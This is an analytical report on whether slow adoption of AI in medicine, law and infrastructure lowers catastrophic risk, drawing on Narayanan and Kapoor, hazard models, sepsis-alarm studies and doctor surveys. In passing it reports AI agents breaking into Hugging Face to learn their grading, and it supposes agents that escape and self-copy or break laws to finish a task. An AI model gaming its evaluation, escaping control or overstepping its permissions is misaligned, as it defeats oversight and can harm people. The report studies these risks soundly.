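# Does slow adoption of AI in safety-critical sectors reduce the risk of catastrophe?

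## The argument that slow adoption limits catastrophe

The slow-adoption argument is a reply to the fear that rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) could soon end in catastrophe. It rests on the difference between inventing a capability and putting it to use. Hospitals, courts and power companies adopt new technology slowly because regulators demand proof of safety, injured people sue, large organizations are slow to change their habits, and professionals will not depend on a tool that fails unpredictably. As long as these constraints hold, the argument goes, AI can do only limited harm, and society has time to correct its mistakes.

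The factors that slow adoption matter most in safety-critical sectors, such as medicine, criminal justice, power supply and aviation, where an error can kill, injure or do grave harm to people's rights. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of a million deaths or more, or an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A hospital program that overlooks infections may kill dozens of people and still fall far short of a catastrophe in this sense.

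The best-known version of the argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025. They use "normal" to class AI with electricity and the internet, not to call it unimportant, and they expect its largest economic and social effects to take decades. They present this as a worldview and as their median forecast, but give no probabilities.

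### From a new method to a changed hospital

Narayanan and Kapoor define four terms for how AI moves from the laboratory into everyday life. *Invention* is developing new AI methods that extend what AI can do, such as large language models (the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT). *Innovation* is turning those methods into products and applications. *Adoption* is a decision by a person, team or firm to use the technology. *Diffusion* is the wider social process by which adoption spreads, and for a disruptive technology it can require new forms of organization, new social norms and new laws.

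In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan traced one case, AI in programming, along this path and gave a measure for each step. He split diffusion into early adoption and the slower adaptation that follows.

| Stage | Example | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests of capability) |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Uplift studies (trials of how much a tool helps people at work) |
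| Diffusion: early adoption | Individuals create simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Diffusion: adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators |

People get confused when they use a measure of one stage as evidence about another. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is very little evidence of whether it can practise law. They are similarly cautious about adoption surveys. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, so their use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Adaptation can take longer still. Factories became little more productive from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came once owners had rearranged whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired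 and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor often use a fifth word, *deployment*, but don't include it in their list of definitions. In this report, it means making a system available for use, whether or not anyone changes how they work because of it. In September 2025, they stressed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "deployment is not diffusion". Their example is the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after OpenAI released them, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day.

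The word "adoption" can hide a lot, including whether anyone is using the AI. Suppose a hospital with 300 doctors adds a chatbot to its patient-records software. All 300 can open it, but none has to. The hospital has deployed AI, but no doctor has used it yet.

Some months later, most of the doctors use the chatbot to type up dictated notes and draft letters. A survey would now count them as AI users, though they use it only for clerical work. Later, they begin to describe difficult cases to it and ask what they may have missed. This use is more serious because a wrong answer can mislead a tired doctor, but the doctor still makes the diagnosis and signs the prescription. After one more change, the system reads the record, picks a drug and dose, and sends the order to the pharmacy without a doctor's approval.

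In the example, only the hospital where AI prescribes alone has delegated authority to it, meaning that the AI can take a consequential action without a person's approval. Everywhere else, an error has to get past a doctor before it reaches a patient. How much this protects patients depends on how carefully the doctor checks. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that when a human must review every AI decision, the reviewer tends to start approving decisions without checking them, or else a less careful competitor wins the business. A doctor who signs hundreds of AI-written prescriptions a day without reading them has handed most of the authority to the AI, even though each prescription still formally requires the doctor's approval.

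Statistics blur these degrees of adoption. The American Medical Association reported that a majority of doctors use AI, but, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in the guide, the figure covers the transcription of dictated notes as well as advice on diagnosis. About 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The majority figure could therefore mostly reflect the use of AI for paperwork.

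### Four premises

To get from slow hospitals to a lower risk of catastrophe, the argument needs four premises:

1. Safety-critical sectors adopt AI slowly.
2. What slows them will last as AI improves.
3. People use the time gained to find and correct faults.
4. Catastrophic harm comes mainly through the use of AI in such sectors.

If premise 1 is false, there is no delay. If premise 2 is false, the delay ends just as AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous. If people do nothing useful with the time, they face the same danger later. And if catastrophe can happen without AI being used in safety-critical sectors, caution in hospitals and courts does little to prevent it.

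Narayanan and Kapoor state the first of these outright. Their evidence in *AI as Normal Technology* is a list, from their earlier research, of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or whether a child is at risk of mistreatment. They found that most used decades-old statistical techniques, mainly regression, and none used transformers, the design behind modern language models. They give safety as a major reason, because the more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee every situation in which it might fail. The list is good evidence about official scoring systems, which an institution has to buy, test and install, but weaker evidence about chatbots, which a doctor or lawyer can use without asking anyone.

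They also explicitly predict that slow diffusion will remain the norm in high-consequence tasks (premise 2), even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because the limits lie outside the AI system. With a better model, the rules for medical devices would still apply, mistakes made while learning to use it would still harm patients, and organizations would still run on knowledge that nobody has written down.

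Narayanan and Kapoor come close to stating premise 3, which concerns the use of the time gained. They describe a kind of staged trust, in which a system has to prove reliable in less critical work long before anyone lets it near a consequential decision. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored the traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, and it would never get as far as a more important job. Narayanan and Kapoor also grant that regulation would be harder if adoption were so rapid that regulators could act only when it was too late, but they say they have seen no adoption of that speed in consequential tasks. Premise 3 goes further, because it requires that somebody looks for the faults during the delay and that the faults which matter most appear in minor work.

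Premise 4 is a reconstruction. Narayanan and Kapoor do write that benefits and risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development", and a reader could take this for the same idea. Whether it is depends on what "deployment" means, which they do not define. If it means that hospitals and courts let AI act, then slow adoption does limit the risk. If it means that a system is available to the public, slow adoption does not limit the risk, because new systems now become available at once. The guide itself describes the deployment of new capabilities as instantaneous.

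The two authors have since explicitly rejected premise 4 for misuse, meaning harm done by a person who uses AI with ill intent. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, notes that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organizations adopt technology. The two authors had also excluded military AI from the start. Still, anyone who argues that the world is safe because hospitals are cautious relies on premise 4, whether or not they state it.

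### What Narayanan and Kapoor claim about safety

Narayanan and Kapoor's own case about catastrophe rests mostly on grounds other than slow adoption. In their September 2025 guide, they separate their conclusions about the economy from those about safety and write that the arguments behind them "don't overlap much". The economic argument is that better AI will not by itself overcome the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is primarily that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims match those of its developers and users. They think such control is possible, not especially hard, and within reach of existing science. They acknowledge that a reader can consistently accept the economic conclusions and doubt the safety ones.

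*AI as Normal Technology* uses "control" to mean a collection of methods, many of them borrowed from older branches of engineering. They include audits before and during use, monitoring that calls in a human when a system behaves oddly, fail-safes, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a set limit, and the rule of "least privilege", which gives a program access only to what its task requires. The paper also proposes resilience, the capacity of a society to take a shock, limit the damage and keep working, as the main policy against catastrophic risk. Resilience includes downstream defence, which is protection placed at the targets of an attack rather than in the AI model.

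In Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, slow adoption helps against some dangers more than others. It helps most with accidents and with careless races between companies to deploy AI, because it gives regulators a chance to act sector by sector. It also helps somewhat with misalignment, where an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user, because extending trust in stages should keep an unreliable system away from important decisions. But they place the primary defence against misalignment downstream of the model, and they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They also mention that an obscure company might lose control of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself), which then escapes and copies itself. Slow uptake in hospitals would not prevent this. Their argument about misuse does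 not rely on slow adoption.

They say the development most likely to prove them wrong is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. In the main text of the guide, they argue that this would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside its technical design. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan repeated the reservation in July 2026 in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul. He argued that the framework is correct and useful unless and until some discontinuity arrives, but added that he was not very worried about self-improvement.

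The slow-adoption argument is therefore only part of their position. Their case for control and resilience doesn't depend on it. Showing that hospitals will stay cautious for 30 years also wouldn't establish that the world is safe from AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's work in 2026 has treated diffusion and safety separately. On diffusion, their index of essays lists pieces on legal services and software engineers, and a paper that aims to measure the capability-reliability gap, the difference between what an AI system can do at its best and what it does dependably. On safety, they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), Thompson found that the normal-technology view fitted much of the evidence, including ordinary economic growth and American unemployment under 5%, and then asked what would follow if it were wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan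 answered that their forecast of slow labour-market change depends on the speed of diffusion, while their view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability and on how much governments invest in resilience.

In September 2026 they published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which they describe as their most substantial writing on AI safety since the original essay. They wrote it after a run of incidents at the leading AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. In the most prominent, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded in an evaluation. The break-in did not depend on hospitals, courts or utilities adopting AI. Two months later the pair founded a research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, with the AI researcher Rishi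 Bommasani. In the announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the three write that human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than progress in capabilities will. They propose managing risk with a broad set of defences and call resilience the most neglected of them.

The main opponent of this view is the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of self-improvement and become capable enough to overcome the supposed limits. It also argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace of adoption.

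The two camps disagree less about the next few years than this suggests. In November 2025 members of both published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that nobody should give today's AI autonomous control over critical systems, and that AI will keep spreading through the economy fairly gradually until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and more cheaply. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed. They do not expect this, because they think strong AGI could come only from a long cycle of real-world use and correction, which would limit the speed of development. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed the statement gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for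 strong AGI.

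## How a delay in adoption could lower the risk

Slow adoption can limit or delay harm from AI in three ways. While few hospitals and power companies depend on AI, a fault in it can affect only a few people. Early users may also find faults in time for later users to avoid them. Finally, a delay postpones some harm without preventing it, so it matters which of these effects it has.

### Exposure, learning and postponement

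Suppose an AI system that prescribes drugs misreads a common abbreviation and orders ten times the right dose, and nobody knows about the fault. If 1% of hospitals let the system prescribe without a doctor's approval, the fault can harm only their patients. Slow adoption therefore limits the harm even before anyone finds the fault, but only as long as few hospitals use the system this way.

Learning from early failures gives longer protection. If a pharmacist at one of the first hospitals notices the overdoses and the developer corrects the fault, every hospital that adopts later gets a safer system. This works only if the failure is visible, someone reports it, the developer knows how to fix it, and the later system resembles the one that failed. A delay gives people time to do this but doesn't ensure that they will.

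If nobody notices the fault, it is still there when the other hospitals adopt the system ten years later, and the delay has only postponed the overdoses. Fewer patients die during those ten years, so the risk by the end of the decade is lower. The eventual risk is the same unless something else has improved in the meantime, such as the pharmacies' own dose checks.

The same reasoning applies to catastrophes, whose risk can be described by a hazard rate, the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026), an economic model of slowing AI development, distinguishes two kinds of hazard. State hazard builds up with every month that a model of a given capability is in the world. Step hazard comes from each advance to a stronger model and depends on the size of the advance rather than its speed. A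 developer that slows down spreads the same advances over more months, so the total step hazard stays the same.

Gan's distinction is about AI development, but it also applies to adoption. A power company that lets AI run its grid takes one risk at the handover and another in every month that follows. Delay postpones the handover risk but doesn't reduce it. It reduces the number of risky months only if the danger ends on a fixed date, for example because a safer control system will arrive in 2050 regardless. If the end is delayed by as much as the start, the number of risky months stays the same.

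A delay is valuable if people use the time to build better safeguards. In the companion model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a year of safety research at a developer's usual level of effort cuts the hazard of every later AI model to about 36% of what it would have been. Gan fitted this figure to the AI Futures Project's judgments about risk, and acknowledges that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. A ten-year delay could therefore reduce the risk a great deal or hardly at all, depending largely on work done outside the sectors that wait.

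### Capability overhang

AI keeps improving while slow sectors wait, so the gap between what it can do and what they use it for grows. The Global Governance Institute's *The Capability Overhang* (2026) uses its title phrase for this gap and describes models that can carry out complex tasks organizations and regulators have not yet absorbed. Microsoft, which would gain from faster adoption because it sells AI to businesses, calls the gap between what models can do and what companies deploy "enormous". Here, *capability overhang* means only unused capability that could come into use quickly, since that is when the gap is most dangerous.

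The worst form of delay is an overhang, in which adoption is held back and then happens almost all at once. For example, hospitals might refuse for ten years to let AI prescribe, until a staff shortage and a change in the insurance rules persuade nearly all of them to allow it within a year. They would have skipped the weaker systems of the previous decade, whose mistakes might have been small and instructive. Thousands of hospitals would then start with the most capable system available and discover its faults at the same time, with no early users to learn from.

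How quickly unused AI capability comes into use depends on what held adoption back. A legislature can repeal a ban in a day, but an organization needs longer to retrain its staff and redesign its work. The Global Governance Institute cites the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and says organizations then took fifteen years to catch up with the technology. If hospitals need changes on that scale before AI can prescribe, even a lot of unused capability will come into use slowly.

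Using AI without giving it the authority to act makes it easier to grant that authority suddenly later. A hospital that has had a chatbot in its records software for years has already bought the system, connected it to patient data and trained its doctors to use it. Letting the chatbot send prescriptions might take little more than a change of settings.

Gan describes a similar build-up in AI development. In his model, two rival countries pause their most advanced AI research, but their stocks of computer chips keep growing. At the start of the pause, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. Two years later, it would need less than six because it would have more chips, even though neither country's AI had improved.

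### How much adoption a catastrophe needs

The protection slow adoption gives depends on how widely AI must be used for a catastrophe to happen. Some catastrophes would require AI to be used throughout society, others only by a few powerful users, and others only by a developer or an attacker.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how wide adoption of AI could lead to catastrophe. Most writing on existential risk from AI imagines a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh adds "accumulative" risk, in which a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until another shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Her example is set in 2040, when AI assistants, AI agents and connected household devices are everywhere. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated news has made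 public debate almost impossible, and mass surveillance has eroded trust in government. Attackers use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that requires neither an attacker nor a sudden shock. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because they depend on people. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, governments are funded largely by their citizens' taxes, and soldiers and police can refuse orders. If AI replaces workers, taxpayers and soldiers, that dependence disappears, and with it much of the pressure to look after people. The paper compares this with states that are funded by oil and respond less to their citizens. It argues that the loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible and could even end in extinction.

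Slow adoption should help most against catastrophes that adoption itself causes, such as gradual loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which maps routes to catastrophe as chains of events, places much of the defence against gradual loss of control in how society integrates AI.

However, caution in hospitals and power companies would cover only part of the adoption that concerns Kulveit and colleagues. They consider the economy, culture and the state as a whole, and most offices, shops and media companies are not safety-critical. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose business to less careful rivals. Some of the damage could come before adoption, as firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace.

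Learning from failure may not work well here either, because there may be no obvious error, such as a drug overdose, to learn from. Each AI system could do exactly what its owner asked, and the economy could grow quickly, while people gradually lost their influence over the economy and the state.

Both scenarios are open to doubt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the two, finds that both assume technological progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor take slow social damage from AI very seriously but consider it unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They also object that Kasirzadeh's account still relies largely on attackers. This matters for the slow-adoption argument because her attackers would not have to wait for hospitals to adopt AI.

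Other catastrophes would need only a few adopters. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a single AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. A government that automated its army and police could likewise remove the check that comes from soldiers' freedom to disobey. Average adoption is a poor measure of such risks, because even if nineteen out of twenty organizations were careful, the twentieth could still cause a catastrophe if it controlled enough.

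In the remaining cases, slow sectors have no direct part in the harm. An attacker might use AI to design a pathogen, or a developer might lose control of a new model in its own data center before the model has any customers. Gan's step hazard from training a stronger model is another such case. Slow adoption by hospitals and courts could reduce these dangers only indirectly, by giving developers less revenue and less practical experience. This would matter only if developers needed these sectors to keep advancing.

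### Adding up the hazard

A simple formula brings exposure and the different routes to catastrophe together. For each year, multiply the hazard that would come through slow sectors at full adoption by the fraction of adoption they have reached, and then add the hazard by all other routes. The sum over the years is the cumulative hazard, H:

**H = sum over time of [(hazard through slow sectors × their adoption) + hazard by all other routes]**

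**Probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)**

Adoption runs from 0 to 1 and would ideally measure how much authority the sectors have delegated to AI, not how many organizations have bought it. The second line converts the cumulative hazard into a probability (e is about 2.718). This is necessary because a catastrophe can happen in a given year only if it has not happened already.

The figures below are illustrative, not estimates of the actual risk. In the first two cases, slow-adopting sectors contribute a 1% risk of catastrophe per year once they have fully adopted AI, and all other routes to catastrophe together contribute another 1% per year.

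| Case | Slow sectors, at full adoption | Other routes | H after ten years | Ten-year risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full adoption at once | 1% a year | 1% a year | 0.200 | 18.1% |
| Adoption rises evenly from zero to full over 20 years | 1% a year | 1% a year | 0.125 | 11.8% |
| Same delay, but only a tenth of the hazard runs through slow sectors | 0.2% a year | 1.8% a year | 0.185 | 16.9% |

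In the second case, adoption reaches one half after ten years, so it averages a quarter over the decade. The slow sectors contribute 0.025 to the cumulative hazard instead of 0.100, and the risk falls by more than a third. In the third case, the delay is just as long but the risk barely falls, because most of the danger comes from other sources.

Slow adoption can remove no more of the cumulative hazard than the share that runs through the slow sectors. If those sectors never adopted AI, the ten-year risk would fall to 9.5% if half the hazard ran through them, but only to 16.5% if a tenth did. Estimating how much safety slow adoption provides therefore requires an estimate of that share, not just the length of the delay.

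If adoption in the example is spread over 20 years, the total risk still reaches 18.1%, but after a little under 15 years instead of ten. To keep it below that level, people would have to use the extra time to lower one of the two hazards.

An overhang can cancel the benefit of delay. Suppose slow sectors adopt no AI for ten years and then adopt it fully in the eleventh. If the hazards stay as in the first case, the cumulative hazard after 20 years is 0.30, compared with 0.40 under immediate adoption. But if inexperience triples the hazard through slow sectors for the first five years after adoption, that adds 0.10 and brings the total back to 0.40.

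The formula assumes that hazard rises in proportion to adoption, which is wrong where one reckless adopter is enough to cause a catastrophe. It leaves out the one-off risk of each handover. It also treats the two sources of hazard as independent, although a hospital or power company that avoids AI might be less able to defend itself against an attack.

### Two economic models of how fast to adopt

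The formula shows how a delay affects risk, but not whether the delay is worth the benefits lost in the meantime. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) weighs the effect on risk against the lost benefits in a model of an economy with many sectors. Each sector can keep an old technology or move to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case every sector using it suffers damage and some cannot switch back.

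Society does not know at the start whether a disaster is coming. Each year without one makes it less likely that there will ever be one, so people gradually become more confident. A planner who wants the best result for society should let a sector adopt when:

**extra output now > μ × λ × η × lasting loss if the sector cannot switch back**

Here μ is the current subjective probability that a disaster will eventually happen, λ is the rate at which it would arrive in that case, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. If η is zero, the right-hand side is zero and the sector should adopt as soon as the new technology produces more than the old one, so irreversibility is the only reason for delay in this model.

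In their numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, its expected arrival is after 20 years (a rate of 5% a year), and half the sectors cannot switch back. The product of these three terms is only 0.5% a year. Yet full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, because the damage lasts and is as large as the sector's output or several times larger. If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short wait gives up little compared with the large benefits still to come.

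Private firms would adopt AI faster than is best for society, since they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. One remedy in their model is to bar the sectors with the most potential for harm from using the technology until it looks safe enough, and to let the others choose freely. Strict rules for medicine and power supply resemble this policy only if those are the sectors where AI could do the most damage.

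Two of their assumptions favour delay. The first is that society learns about a technology's harms as time passes, however little it uses the technology. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only through use. In his model of learning by doing, the chance of detecting a real harm equals the rate of adoption, so society learns very little from very cautious adoption. If a technology has a 20% chance of being harmful and nothing goes wrong, that chance falls only to about 18% at 10% adoption, but to about 11% at 50% adoption.

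A small example of Gans's two-period model shows how much the best policy depends on whether users can abandon the technology. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and that there is a 26% chance that it also does damage of 4. The expected result of full adoption in the first period is a loss of 0.04, but adoption also reveals whether the technology is harmful. If users can then abandon it, they keep the second-period benefit in the 74% of cases where it is safe, and the expected total, without discounting the future, is a gain of 0.70. The best policy is therefore to adopt at once, despite the small expected loss in the first period.

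If users cannot go back, full adoption gives an expected loss of 0.08, because a harmful technology keeps doing damage. Adopting halfway at first gives an expected gain of about 0.14. This fits Gans's general result that when adoption is irreversible and people learn by doing, an optimist should slow down, while a moderate pessimist may do well to adopt a little in order to learn. With lab learning, gaining information is never a reason to adopt faster.

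Both ways of learning are possible in medicine. Gans notes that regulators already screen drugs and medical treatments before general use. He expects screening to work when behaviour in the test resembles behaviour in the world. It works less well when people change their habits in response to the technology. For example, a trial might show how often an AI system misreads a scan, but not whether doctors will have stopped checking its answers five years later.

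Gans has in mind mainly job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which a society can experience and then respond to. His argument for fast adoption is much weaker for catastrophes, because learning by doing is useful only if smaller failures give warning first. If the first clear sign of danger is an irreversible loss of control, it is too late to apply the lesson.

The second assumption that favours delay, made in both models, is that damage grows with adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that adoption affects only how much damage a disaster does, not whether or when it happens, though they acknowledge that early adoption might raise the risk or help people learn. If the damage were the same however many sectors had adopted AI, as it might be if an attacker used AI to design a pathogen, the planner's reason for delay would disappear. Hospitals that held back would give up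 the benefits of AI and still face the same pathogen.

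## How far medicine, law and infrastructure have adopted AI

The first premise of the slow-adoption argument is that safety-critical sectors adopt AI slowly. Whether this is true depends on what counts as adoption. Most American doctors now use AI for something, but programs that prescribe without a doctor's approval are still rare enough to make the news. It therefore helps to ask both how many people in each sector use AI and which decisions it can make alone.

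### Old prediction tools and a sepsis alarm

*Against Predictive Optimization*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with Angelina Wang and Solon Barocas, lists about 50 prediction systems, most of them based on regression. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor add that institutions rarely used even random forests, a machine-learning method from around 2000. They conclude that AI diffusion in these fields lags decades behind innovation.

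The list supports only the conclusion that courts, insurers and child-protection agencies avoided newer methods of prediction. They did adopt prediction itself, since the same essay acknowledges that such systems have proliferated. Even an old, simple model can have a lot of authority. If a judge detains every defendant whom a regression model rates as high-risk, those ratings in effect determine who goes to jail.

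Their other main example is an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs can fail. Epic, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, built a model that scores a patient's risk of sepsis from their record. It seemed accurate in internal tests. Andrew Wong and colleagues then tested it independently on records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

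Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%. Set to go off at a score of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended, the alarm would have missed 67% of these cases. It would also have gone off in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

The model did worse on the wards than in internal tests partly because of a mistake in the training data, which included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In the old records used for testing, an antibiotic order is strong evidence of sepsis, so the model scored well. On the ward, an alarm would be useful before the doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, when that evidence is still missing.

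Narayanan and Kapoor blame the failure on the difficulty of catching such errors in complex models that draw on any data available. They may be right about the data, but the model was not very complex. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a penalized regression with fixed coefficients, from the same family as most of the systems on their list. Evidently, a system can be unsafe even if it uses an old, simple method.

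The model's accuracy also varied greatly between hospitals. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Independent tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. In November 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a more complex method and is trained on each hospital's own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports higher AUCs for this version, between 0.82 and 0.92, across 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. But the model still produced many alarms, and a low proportion of them were correct.

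The speed with which hospitals deployed the sepsis alarm counts against premise 1. Hundreds of American hospitals have installed the second version, and hospitals commonly install such tools without first testing them on their own patients. But they did not let the alarm treat anyone, so a doctor could prevent any harm from a false alarm by ignoring it. A missed case could still hurt a patient whose doctor had come to rely on the alarm.

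Both examples also predate chatbots, which doctors can use without waiting for a hospital to install anything.

### What doctors use AI for

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* found that 72% of physicians use AI for at least one task. The association's announcement, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), gave a higher figure of 81%, up from 38% in 2023. The 81% covers all doctors who reported "any awareness or use" of AI, including 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The 2023 questionnaire had no option for unsure doctors, so the 81% and 38% don't measure the same thing.

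A fairer comparison counts only doctors who named at least one task they use AI for. Their share rose from 38% in 2023 to 48% in 2024 and 72% in early 2026. The association's earlier headline, *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*, relied on a 2024 figure of 66% that combined this 48% with the 18% who were unsure. Even the corrected trend is approximate, because the list of tasks grew from 15 to 17 and doctors chose whether to take part. Still, the share nearly doubled in about three years, which is fast for medicine.

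The breakdown by task shows where the growth came from.

| Task | Doctors using AI for it, 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts and visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
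| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Narayanan and Kapoor stressed how few doctors used AI to help with diagnosis. That share has risen to 17%, still a small minority. The survey's category, "assistive diagnosis", would cover software that marks suspicious areas on a scan as well as chatbots. Among doctors who thought this kind of help relevant to their work, 45% either already had it or expected to start using it within the year.

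The 17% probably understates how much AI affects medical decisions. The use that grew most, from 13% to 39%, was summarizing research and standards of care. Unlike typing up dictated notes, this use can influence treatment even when the AI has no authority over it. For example, a doctor who asks which drug is now recommended for a heart condition and gets an outdated answer may prescribe the wrong one.

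For most tasks in the table, a doctor can check the AI's output before it reaches the patient. Translation is an exception, because a doctor who needs a translation usually can't judge whether it is right. The published results do not show how often doctors check the output for the other tasks.

Some professionals also use AI without their organization's approval. Charlotte Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,006 British family doctors for *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care* (2024), when doctors had little official guidance on chatbots. One in five had used ChatGPT or a similar tool in their practice, and 28% of those users had asked it to suggest possible diagnoses. In the American survey, 71% of doctors were concerned about patients' privacy when using AI tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools the institution provided. Neither survey directly counted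 unapproved use, which is hard to measure because people may not admit to breaking workplace rules.

### Where AI makes medical decisions alone

Medicine has been delegating decisions to AI for longer. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology. Most help a specialist who still reads the image. In 2018, however, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist's interpretation. If it detects more than mild damage, the patient goes to an eye specialist, who decides on treatment.

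Doctors may make little use of an AI device even after regulators authorize it. Kevin Wu and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023), examined claims for AI procedures from 2018 to mid-2023. Only two uses, assessing coronary artery disease and detecting diabetic eye damage, had passed 10,000 claims. Claims omit any AI that doctors don't bill for separately, but the low totals fit the idea that formal, regulated AI spreads slowly.

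Prescribing gives an AI more authority than screening does. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company followed a contract with safety and privacy protections. Federal law does not allow AI prescribing either, but the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

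A patient pays $4, chooses from about 190 drugs for chronic conditions and answers some questions. The AI can renew a clinician's existing prescription for up to 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug or change the treatment. The list leaves out injections, pain-management drugs and drugs for attention-deficit disorder.

Early news coverage made Utah's AI prescription renewal pilot sound more autonomous than it was. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described renewals "without physician involvement", though it also explained that doctors would first review 250 prescriptions in each drug class. About three months after the launch, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its page about the agreement that every request still needed a licensed practitioner's authorization. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot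 program in Utah* reported that doctors were still reviewing the AI's work after seven months.

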